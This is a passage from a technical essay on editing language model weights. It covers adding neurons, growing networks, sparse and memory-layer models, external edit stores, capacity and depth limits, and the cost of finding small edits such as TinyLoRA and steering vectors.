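The reading is 1 for k₁ and −0.5 for each of the other keys. The neuron turns −0.5 into zero, so the output for k₁ changes by δ and the outputs for the other two keys stay the same. Without the cut-off at zero, each of those two outputs would change by −δ/2, which is no better than editing the matrix alone.

The same method works for any number of inputs, as long as they are distinct and have the same length. Suppose every input has length 1, and let t be the largest value of k·x among the listed inputs other than k. The neuron

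max(0, k·x − t) / (1 − t)

gives 1 for k and 0 for everything else on the list. This is elementary geometry and does not come from the works cited here. Transformers roughly meet the condition on length, because they rescale each vector before the feed-forward part reads it.

Llama-3-8B passes vectors with 4,096 entries between its layers, so the added neuron needs 4,096 weights for its input, 4,096 for its output and one for its threshold. Ten thousand edits, each adding one neuron, would add 82 million weights, or about 1 per cent of the model.

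The neuron is exact only for inputs on the list. Suppose a rephrased question has a product of 0.95 with k, and a question about a neighbouring subject has a product of 0.8. With t at 0.5, the rephrased question gets 90 per cent of the change and the neighbouring one gets 60 per cent. With t at 0.9, the neighbouring question gets none of the change, but the rephrased one gets only half. If the neighbouring question were closer to k than the rephrased one, no threshold could exclude it and still change the answer to the rephrased one. The editor would then need a reading direction that follows the meaning of the question.

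### Patching a model's mistakes

*Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) works this way. It freezes the original weights and adds neurons to the last feed-forward layer, one for each misclassified input or each wrong token in a generated answer. Gradient descent trains each neuron to activate on that mistake, produce the right answer and stay inactive on 40,000 stored inputs from other examples.

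The researchers tested the editor on real mistakes made by BART-base, a question-answering model with 139 million weights. In each run, the editor corrected about 139 mistakes, one after another. In the table, retained accuracy is the edited model's accuracy on unseen questions as a percentage of the unedited model's.

| Editor | Rephrased questions (%) | Corrections that lasted (%) | Accuracy retained (%) |
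|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 68 | 43 | 91.0 |
| Transformer-Patcher | 82 | 99 | 99.6 |
| Transformer-Patcher without stored inputs | 94 | 21 | 15.4 |

The last row shows that a model's behaviour can change even when its old weights are frozen. Without the stored inputs, the new neurons fired on unrelated questions and overrode the original answers. That version also did best on rephrased questions, so added neurons face the same trade-off between generality and locality as edits to a matrix.

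In a longer run of 2,308 edits, 97 per cent of the corrections lasted and the model kept 94.8 per cent of its accuracy, while growing by 4.5 per cent. The unedited model made 2,766 mistakes on the same questions, so some patches also prevented later mistakes. Huang and colleagues suggest using patches temporarily. Once enough mistakes have accumulated, engineers could fine-tune the original model on all of them and remove the patches.

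The study patches the last layer because no later layer can cancel the change. But no later layer can use the change either, so a patch there is unlikely to help with multi-step questions. The study did not measure portability.

### Enlarging a network without changing what it does

An editor can also enlarge a network before adding new information to it. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, widened a layer by copying some of its neurons. Each copy has the same incoming weights as the original, and the original and its copies share its outgoing weights equally. For example, a neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.6 becomes two neurons with outgoing weights of 0.3 each, so the next layer receives the same total. To make a network deeper, they inserted a layer that passes its input through unchanged.

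They tried this on image-recognition networks and then continued training. A widened network reached the same final accuracy as one of the same size trained from scratch, and got there faster.

Identical copies add no new abilities until something makes them differ. Chen and colleagues therefore added a little noise to the copied weights, or trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) also uses a small amount of noise when widening transformers, so the enlarged model initially computes almost the same function as the original.

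According to *Landscape-Aware Growing* (2024), preserving a network's function has become a core principle of methods for growing it. This is harder with transformers. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) reports that most earlier methods preserved a transformer's function only approximately, and proposes one that preserves it exactly, whichever dimension grows.

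*Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) applies the idea to learning new tasks. The method doubles the width of the feed-forward layers and adjusts the second matrix to keep the output the same. It then freezes the old weights and trains only the new ones, which in a model with a billion weights number about 60 per cent of the original total. As with Transformer-Patcher, freezing the old weights guarantees the old behaviour only until the new ones start to change the output.

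Preserving the function also doesn't determine how well the larger model will learn. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) studies how to choose among several widened versions of a model when little computing power is left to train them.

### Can spare width separate features without training?

Copying neurons alone does not reduce interference. Every key gets duplicate entries, so if three keys added up to zero before, they still do. The least-interference bound stays the same.

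Adding neurons with different reading directions helps. If their outgoing weights start at zero, the network computes the same function as before, but each key gains an entry from each new neuron. Suppose an editor has to preserve 20,000 keys in a Llama-3-8B layer, where each key has 14,336 entries. Adding 5,664 neurons with unrelated reading directions would give each key 20,000 entries, which is generally enough to make all the keys linearly independent. The editor could then change the output for any one key without affecting the other 19,999, and without using gradient descent.

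This takes about 46 million weights, less than 1 per cent of the model. But a million keys would take about 8 billion, as many as the model already has. Independence also doesn't guarantee a good edit, because keys that the new neurons barely separate still need a large change to the matrix.

It is harder to split a neuron that already serves two features into one neuron per feature. If the neuron computes max(0, a + b), where a and b are its readings for the two features, an editor could replace it with two neurons that compute max(0, a) and max(0, b). The new neurons' outputs add up to the original output when neither reading is negative. But if a is 1 and b is −0.4, the original neuron gives 0.6 and the new pair gives a total of 1. The network may depend on the lower output, because subtracting one signal from another is one way to suppress false readings.

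*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) measured how splitting neurons affects the overlap between features in small networks that started with eight neurons. On its largest problem, with 128 logical variables, splitting neurons according to the problem's structure raised a measure of how much room the features have from 7.7 to 16.9. Random splitting raised it to 13.8, and did slightly better than structured splitting on the next-largest problem. Extra neurons can reduce overlap even when nobody knows which features belong together. These figures don't show how much of the gain would remain without training.

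Widening the feed-forward layers also leaves the running total that carries information between layers at the same width, 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B, so features that overlap there still overlap. Widening the running total means changing every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also train a network with less overlap from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

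The models learned from Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a bracket correctly, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else in the model held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same overall prediction error.

One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the matching quotation mark. It needs 12 nodes and 9 connections:

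- One neuron detects that a quotation has opened.
- Another neuron registers whether the mark is single or double.
- An attention head carries this information to the point where the quotation should end.

The circuit's four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. An editor changing this behaviour could check the other 32 for side effects. A circuit for counting nested brackets is less self-contained. Its 6 channels have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

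Small circuits should make edits easier to contain, but Gao and colleagues tested how well people could understand the models, not how well they could edit them. They saw that the bracket circuit averages over the preceding text and correctly predicted that it would fail on very long lists. Similarly capable dense models failed in the same way. However, the researchers acknowledge that their circuits do not pass stricter tests of whether an explanation matches what the network does.

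Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Reducing the number of nonzero weights without changing the model's total size makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Even so, the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

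Very sparse networks are inefficient partly because of hardware. Chips multiply matrices fastest when they can move whole blocks of numbers together, but scattered weights have to be routed individually. Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips could not remove this disadvantage, and call it a fundamental constraint. It limits how efficiently a very sparse network can run but has no bearing on how cleanly someone could edit it.

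Later work supports the claim that weight-sparse networks are easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in the dense model Pythia-70m. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists as problems the extra computing power these networks need and the difficulty of scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

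A sparse model might also help an editor work on an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model and learned maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. This preliminary experiment changed only the dense model's activations, not its weights. Applying the method more widely assumes that the two models work in similar ways, and *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) treats the level of sparsity as one factor that can affect conclusions about circuits.

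### Memory layers that change a few slots at a time

A network can store some of its knowledge more separately while keeping most of its dense weights. A memory layer replaces a feed-forward part with a large table of keys and values, and each token uses only the few entries whose keys match it best. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) put a table of a million entries in the middle of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Each token looked up 32 entries in each of four parallel searches.

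Training every slot that a new fact used still caused forgetting, because some slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. The researchers therefore trained only the slots that the new text used often and other text used rarely. They gave slot i the score

[c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

where c(i) is the number of times the new text uses the slot, N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a background sample, and n(i) is how many of those batches use the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that appears in all of them scores zero. This does a similar job to the matrix C in ROME.

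The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, updating only 500 slots at a time. The table shows how much its score fell on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions.

| Training method | Fall in score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89 |
| LoRA | 71 |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11 |

Sparse memory fine-tuning learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods. The memory model was trained with a different optimisation algorithm from the others, but it still forgot less when all three methods used the same one. Lin and colleagues found that a fact typically involved 100 to 500 slots, although changing 25 was enough for two of the three questions they show in detail.

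*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already been trained. It reports minimal forgetting with this method, whereas full fine-tuning severely damaged performance on mathematics problems. An existing model can therefore gain memory layers without being retrained from scratch, though it still needs some training to use them.

New weights cause no forgetting when they are active only for inputs that contain a new token. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) taught a model that a new token stood for multiplication. Full fine-tuning cut the model's accuracy on addition from 100 per cent to zero, but training only the new token's vector left it at 100. The token marks exactly when the new knowledge applies, but questions about a corrected fact contain no such marker because people ask them in ordinary words.

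### Keeping edits outside the network

The most complete separation leaves the network unchanged and stores edits outside it. INLAY, a system Singh built, keeps each edit as a table row containing the new answer's tokens and a numerical summary of the question. When a question is similar enough to a stored one, INLAY raises the scores of those tokens as the model generates its answer. Adding a row takes 5 to 15 milliseconds, and deleting it removes the edit completely. When no row matches, the output is identical to the original model's.

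Stored edits can't overwrite one another, but the matching step can still go wrong. The table compares INLAY with three other methods on Qwen2.5-7B. WISE keeps edits in a side memory and chooses between it and the original weights. CounterFact scores are percentages, and an unedited model would score 100 on neighbouring facts. RippleEdits scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | CounterFact, edited facts | CounterFact, rephrased questions | CounterFact, neighbouring facts | RippleEdits |
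|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 80 | 49 | 41 | 0.44 |
| INLAY | 100 | 88 | 82 | 0.29 |
| WISE | 100 | 86 | 100 | 0.14 |
| ROME | 100 | 55 | 95 | 0.15 |

With single edits, retrieval and INLAY disturbed neighbouring facts more than ROME did, even though they changed no weights. INLAY held only one edit at a time in the CounterFact test, so its errors there came from applying that edit to the wrong questions. With many edits stored, it also has to choose among them. In a run of 400 edits on GPT-2 XL, locality was 57 per cent. Singh raised it to 100 per cent by requiring the best match to be clearly better than the second best.

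INLAY also repeats stored answers without reasoning from them, because it acts only when the model is selecting its output words. Retrieval gives the model the fact before it starts to reason, which is probably why retrieval leads on RippleEdits. Retrieval also performed best in the broader comparison by Ren and colleagues.

Most benchmarks hardly test whether a system ignores stored edits when it should. Singh tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three datasets and found none where ignoring the stored edit was the only correct choice. When he removed the relevant edit for half of the questions, ignoring the remaining edits became the only correct choice for 52 of those questions.

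An outside memory also adds work to every query, because the system has to search the store and, with retrieval, the model has to read more text. For example, adding a 100-token passage to a 20-token question makes the input six times as long. A weight edit takes computing power once, then adds little or no work to later queries. Lin and colleagues also doubt that retrieval suits skills such as coding, where it is hard to know which past experience to look up.

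### Which of these count as editing?

Adding a neuron counts as weight editing. It is equivalent to adding a spare neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, which doesn't change the network's output, and then editing those weights. The first step by itself only prepares the network for editing, and training a sparse network from scratch produces a different network. Sparse memory fine-tuning is a borderline case because it uses gradient descent but updates only weights selected to protect other knowledge. Retrieval and INLAY change the system around the network, so they are alternatives to weight editing.

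Adding neurons can remove interference between distinct inputs for any finite list of inputs, which confirms that this interference in a fixed matrix is a limit of the present weights. Added neurons can't separate identical inputs, such as the names that share a key in GPT-J's first layer. To edit those names separately, the editor has to write to a later layer.

Adding room to a network still leaves the problem of deciding which new questions an edit should affect. Transformer-Patcher failed without stored examples of what to leave alone, memory layers lost earlier knowledge when they updated the wrong slots, and INLAY stored its edits separately but still applied them to neighbouring facts. Solving this takes better information about what questions mean and which answers should change, whether the editor writes to old weights, new neurons or an outside table.

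## Ceilings set by parameter count and depth

Adding neurons or memory slots gives an editing method more capacity. If a network's size and depth stay fixed, some limits hold for every possible setting of its weights, and the simplest follows from a counting argument.

A network with W weights of b bits each has 2^(bW) possible settings, so it can't behave in more than 2^(bW) different ways. Suppose it has to answer F questions, each with V possible answers. There are V^F possible answer sheets, and the network needs a different setting for each. Therefore

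bW ≥ F log₂V

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses this argument to prove a lower bound on the number of weights needed to store facts. Choosing one answer from about a million takes 20 bits, so a network with 16-bit weights needs more than one weight for each such fact.

### Two bits per weight, or 3.6

Trained networks store far less than 16 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much with invented biographies. Each person had a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, which together carry 47.6 bits. The model can't infer any of them, so it has to store them. The researchers then measured how uncertain the model remained about the facts, ignoring the other words in each sentence:

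bits stored = N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The loss p₁ measures the model's average error in predicting a name, and p₂ measures its average error in predicting a person's attributes. If the model recalls the attributes perfectly, p₂ is 0 and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits, plus a few bits for the name. If it guesses them at random, e^p₂ equals S₀ and the attributes contribute 0 bits.

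"Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" reports results for models with between one million and half a billion weights. When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit. At 1,000 exposures, it stayed near 2 bits across several transformer designs, even without feed-forward layers. Attention layers can evidently store facts too, although ROME and its successors write only to the feed-forward layers.

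Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings instead. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. The researchers calculated how many bits were needed to encode the strings using the trained model's predictions, and counted the bits saved as memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight.

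Neither study tested why the two figures differ, but the figures measure different things. The total for random strings includes everything in each string, while the total for biographies includes only the facts, even though the model also has to learn English sentences in many wordings and connect each name to its attributes in any order. Training time may also matter. Morris and colleagues trained each model on about two billion strings, so each string in a dataset of one million got about 2,000 exposures. But Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training beyond 1,000 exposures would raise their figure.

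Two studies add further estimates. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained another family of transformers on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) froze a trained model and measured only how much the added low-rank matrices could store.

| Study | Material stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | Random strings | 3.51 |
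| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | Random strings | 3.83 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.00 |

The adapter result is the closest to editing. It suggests that changes to a finished model can store information roughly as densely as weights trained from scratch.

All these figures measure what training achieved, and a better procedure might store more. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because gradient descent may not find the best weights. Doubling the precision of the weights raised capacity by only 9 per cent, so most of the extra bits added no storage. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained weights to 8 bits without losing any capacity, though rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. The proven ceiling for 8-bit weights is 8 bits per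 weight, four times what their 8-bit models stored.

An editor doesn't need gradient descent to store facts efficiently. *MLPs are Hebbians* constructs the weights of small feed-forward networks directly from the facts. For F facts, the number of weights grows in proportion to F log F. The counting bound grows at the same rate when the number of possible answers grows with the number of facts.

### Whether deployed models are full

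At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 16 billion bits, or about 800 million facts of 20 bits each. The longest editing runs so far wrote about 20,000 facts. Those facts take up 400,000 bits, which is one part in 40,000 of the model's capacity and only about 0.3 per cent of the capacity of a single feed-forward matrix in Llama-3-8B, which has 59 million weights. A shortage of total capacity could explain the failures in those runs only if the models were already almost full.

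Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion weights that takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. In their own experiments on ordinary text, small models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to replace these details with general patterns. A model trained on far more text than it can hold has probably reached capacity too.

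*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) gives indirect evidence in the same direction. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 models with published weights, the logarithm of the number of weights explained 91 per cent of the variation in scores. Newer models scored no better than older ones of the same size, within the precision of the test. If the older models had had plenty of spare capacity, better training should have let newer ones recall more. But the study didn't measure spare capacity directly, and larger models may recall more because they need fewer exposures to learn a rare fact.

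Much of the capacity also probably holds little of value. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion weights could store. When they mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 in models that saw each useful fact 100 times in training. Starting each useful passage with a special marker reduced the loss to a factor of two. An editing tool that could find and erase memorised junk would recover some of this capacity.

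A model that already stores as much information as its parameter count allows can still be corrected. Changing the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris replaces one city with another, so the amount of information stays the same. The ceiling restricts editing only when the edits add more information than they remove.

Uncertain answers take more capacity to store than definite ones. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) studied the last layer of a language model, which turns a vector with h entries into scores for d possible tokens. Suppose the layer stores n contexts, each with its own random set of k equally likely next tokens. When the layer reads out one context, interference from the others has a variance of about nk/(hd). Keeping this variance below a fixed level limits n to a constant multiple of hd/k, so a context with k possible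 continuations takes about k times as much capacity as a context with one. Zucchet et al. also proved an upper bound with the same dependence on k, apart from logarithmic factors, for any model of this linear type.

This affects edits whose consequences aren't settled. If an editor wants a model to treat five addresses as equally likely for a former prime minister, storing all five may take five times as much room as storing one. A stock reply such as "I don't know" would presumably take less room, because the model can use the same pattern for many questions.

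### How many features a layer can compute

Networks also have to compute new features from the ones they receive. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how many neurons this takes when features outnumber neurons. In their main problem, each output feature is on when two particular input features are both on. For example, a feature for the Eiffel Tower might need both "tower" and "Paris". In a simpler problem, the network only has to put its input features in a given order.

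In the simpler problem of putting a million features in a given order, the limit comes from the number of bits the weights must store to specify that order. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or about 18.5 million. With 16 bits per weight, the network needs at least 1.16 million weights. If they form one square matrix, it must be at least 1,075 neurons wide.

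Adler and Shavit prove that both problems need at least on the order of m′ log m′ weights and √(m′ log m′) neurons for m′ output features, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Merely representing m′ features takes only about log m′ neurons. An editor might therefore find room for a new feature's direction in a layer that has no capacity left to compute with it.

Adler and Shavit also designed networks that solve both problems with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, close to the minimum. They calculated the weights directly, without training, so an editor could in principle approach the limit.

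The lower bound rests on several assumptions:

- Features are either on or off.
- The order of the outputs matters. Without this requirement the proven bound is weaker.
- Each weight has a fixed number of bits, and the layers are square matrices.

The bound has the same order of growth for a perfect network as for one that is wrong on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below half. It does not depend on the activation function.

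But the result applies to almost all functions in a large family, and a real network may compute unusually regular ones. For example, reversing the order of a million features can be described very briefly. The result also gives only rates of growth, so we can't use it to calculate how many features a layer of Llama-3-8B can compute or how many it already computes.

### What fits into a single pass

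A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, however long the input is, and adding weights to each layer doesn't change that number. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with circuits to work out what this fixed depth rules out.

A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number. A circuit a few threshold gates deep can reproduce the arithmetic of one transformer layer, and its depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. Connecting the circuits for all the layers gives one circuit of fixed depth, whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Computer scientists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰. A fixed-depth transformer that answers in one pass can't solve any problem outside TC⁰.

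The proof allows the precision of the network's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, a looser assumption than the fixed precision of real models. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is used in practice. According to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without intermediate steps place them inside TC⁰.

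Tracking the order of five cups as they are rearranged is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. The input is a list of rearrangements, and the output is the cups' final order. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that researchers widely conjecture that combining rearrangements of five objects is outside TC⁰. The problem is in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no weight edit can make a fixed-depth transformer solve the cup problem in a single pass for lists of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe such limits as holding "even with ideal parameters".

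Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. A second example rests on a safer assumption. The problem is to decide whether a set of facts, rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and forbidden combinations contradict one another. It is outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has ruled out even this possibility.

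Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their limits apply to sufficiently long inputs and that transformers may solve short ones easily. A network can combine the moves in neighbouring pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 moves take ten rounds. If each round took two layers, a 32-layer model could handle 65,536 moves. A model that loses track of the cups after 50 moves is probably far below the ceiling, and a better edit might fix it.

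### Writing out the steps

A language model can get past the single-pass limit by writing intermediate results and reading them back. In the cup problem, it can write down the new order after every move. Each pass then has to apply only one move to the latest order, however many moves there are.

How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write. The table gives Merrill and Sabharwal's results for an input of n tokens.

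| Number of written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most, problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

They could not find a specific reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve. Their positive results for longer chains assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly more general way of rescaling activations than real transformers use. They warn that the number of passes in the last row would probably be impractical for a large model.

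A transformer can also add steps by running the same layers repeatedly before answering. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a transformer looped this way can carry out every deterministic computation that written steps allow, using as many repetitions as there are written steps.

An edit could make the model use these extra steps by writing down each arrangement instead of answering at once, but it can't fit an unlimited number of moves into one pass. Retraining could produce the same behavior and would have the same single-pass limit.

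The ceilings on storage and computation apply to both editing and retraining, because the proofs are based on counting the possible settings of the weights, regardless of how those settings were reached. These limits are therefore no reason to retrain a network of the same size and depth instead of editing it. Retraining is better only if it finds good weights that editing would miss.

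## The cost of finding and checking an edit

A network may have the capacity for a change that nobody knows how to find. Even a change of a few bytes can take many thousands of graded attempts to find. The editor then has to check that the change worked and did no damage elsewhere.

### A change of 26 bytes

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, better at mathematics by training only 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 26 bytes.

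Each number affects many matrices at once. The method, TinyLoRA, changes a matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where UΣVᵀ is the part of W that lies along its two strongest directions, and each P is a small random matrix that stays fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, and groups of matrices share the same ones.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. They report that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to 83 per cent.

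The starting score of 76 is uncertain, because a table in the same paper lists 88.2 per cent on GSM8K for the untrained model and 76.0 for a smaller model with three billion weights. The true gain on GSM8K may therefore be much less than 15 points. Scores on harder tests improved more clearly after training on harder problems.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | Average of six tests |
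|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight.

Anyone who already had the 26 bytes could apply them almost at once, but finding them took far more work than their size suggests. Twenty-six bytes have about 4 × 10⁶² possible settings, so no editor could try them all. In the GSM8K experiment, the model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three rounds, or 90,000 attempts in total. The researchers also tried seven learning rates and three random seeds for each size of edit. If every combination took a full run, the search used about 1.9 million attempts per size.

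Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can work with so few numbers because it gives the model less to store. A model trained to imitate a worked solution has to learn the solution's wording and layout along with the mathematics. A right-or-wrong verdict on the model's own attempt contains at most one bit of information, all of it relevant.

### Adding a skill or releasing one

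The same researchers suggest that 13 numbers could be enough because the model may already have the knowledge it needs, so training only has to change its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Larger models needed smaller edits to get close to the results of full training, which fits this explanation. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and the researchers cite evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training. All their tests were in mathematics.

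A small edit doesn't always mean that the model already had the skill, since some skills have very short descriptions. The case for an existing skill is stronger with TinyLoRA, because its parameters can only mix and rescale directions that each matrix already uses heavily, so they can't encode a new method for solving equations.

Another test uses steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations while it runs. Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, a constant added to its output, so it amounts to a very small weight edit. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a single vector at one layer at a time, and at many layers the vector recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning.

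In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models, using nine pairs of models. For each reasoning model, they grouped the sentences in its solutions by their activations into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step. Typical reasoning steps include checking a result and abandoning a failed approach.

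They then ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and marked the places where the two models predicted different next tokens. They used gradient descent to find one vector per category that moved the base model's predictions towards the reasoning model's. A small extra network set the strength each time a vector was applied.

In the test, the base model wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the researchers added the vector for the category indicated by the reasoning model's activations. The table shows some of the scores on MATH500. The first two reasoning models learned by reinforcement learning, the next two by imitating another model's solutions, and QwQ-32B by imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

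| Reasoning model | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered about 76 per cent of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning and about 11 per cent for the five whose training included imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation also teaches new ones. When the researchers replaced the vectors with random ones of the same length, the base model did worse than with no steering, so the vectors' directions mattered.

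This construction is not a complete edit, because the reasoning model has to run alongside the base model to determine when and how to steer it. An editor putting the improvement into the base model's weights would have to encode those decisions too. Steering also recovered a smaller share of the improvement in the models that had gained most from training. On MATH500, it closed 95 and 83 per cent of the gap for the two smallest models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 50 and 60 per cent for the two largest. Some of what the larger models learned may therefore be new, or at least beyond what a handful of vectors can express.

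A model can also have one part of a skill without the rest. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) took a direction from a base model's activations and added it to a reasoning model built from that base model. The reasoning model then backtracked more often, dropping one line of thought to try another. Adding the same direction to the base model did not make it backtrack, and neither did adding the reasoning model's version of the direction. The base model had a usable signal but no connection from it to the behaviour, so an editor would have to build that connection.

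### Weights written without training

An editor who knows an algorithm for a skill can calculate the weights directly. *Tracr* (2023) does this automatically by translating human-readable code into the weights of a transformer.

A contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs on GitHub shows how compact such weights can be. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer that adds two numbers of up to ten digits with at least 99 per cent accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. The transformer must produce its answer one token at a time, and the surrounding code must work equally well for other tasks. Entrants may set the weights by hand or train them with a general-purpose algorithm. In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry listed had 62, and both got every test pair right.

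Addition suits hand-coding because it breaks down into a few simple steps. The network has to line up matching digits, add them and pass on any carry. For the carry, two neurons are enough. If s is the sum in one column, including any carry from the column before, then

carry = max(0, s − 9) − max(0, s − 10)

is 0 when s is 9 or less and 1 when s is 10 or more. Several hand-coded entries use neurons in this way. A 36-parameter entry gets place values from attention, using a scheme that reduces a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Attention weights are exponentials of the scores, so a reduction of log 10 per position makes each digit count for a tenth as much as its neighbour, just as in ordinary notation.

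Papailiopoulos explains the gap between 10 and 62 parameters by noting that hand-coded weights don't have to be ones that gradient descent can find. But the counts leave out some of the information in a network. The rules count shared weights once and don't count fixed position signals, so an entrant can build knowledge of addition into the design. The 10-parameter network, for example, uses a position signal that repeats every 19 steps. Trained entries can also benefit from a well-chosen design.

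The gap may also shrink as training improves. Several contestants found that trained networks suddenly lost accuracy below about 800 parameters. Later contestants got down to 311 by restricting matrices to rank three, and others have since reached 62. The apparent limit at 800 came from how people had been training the networks.

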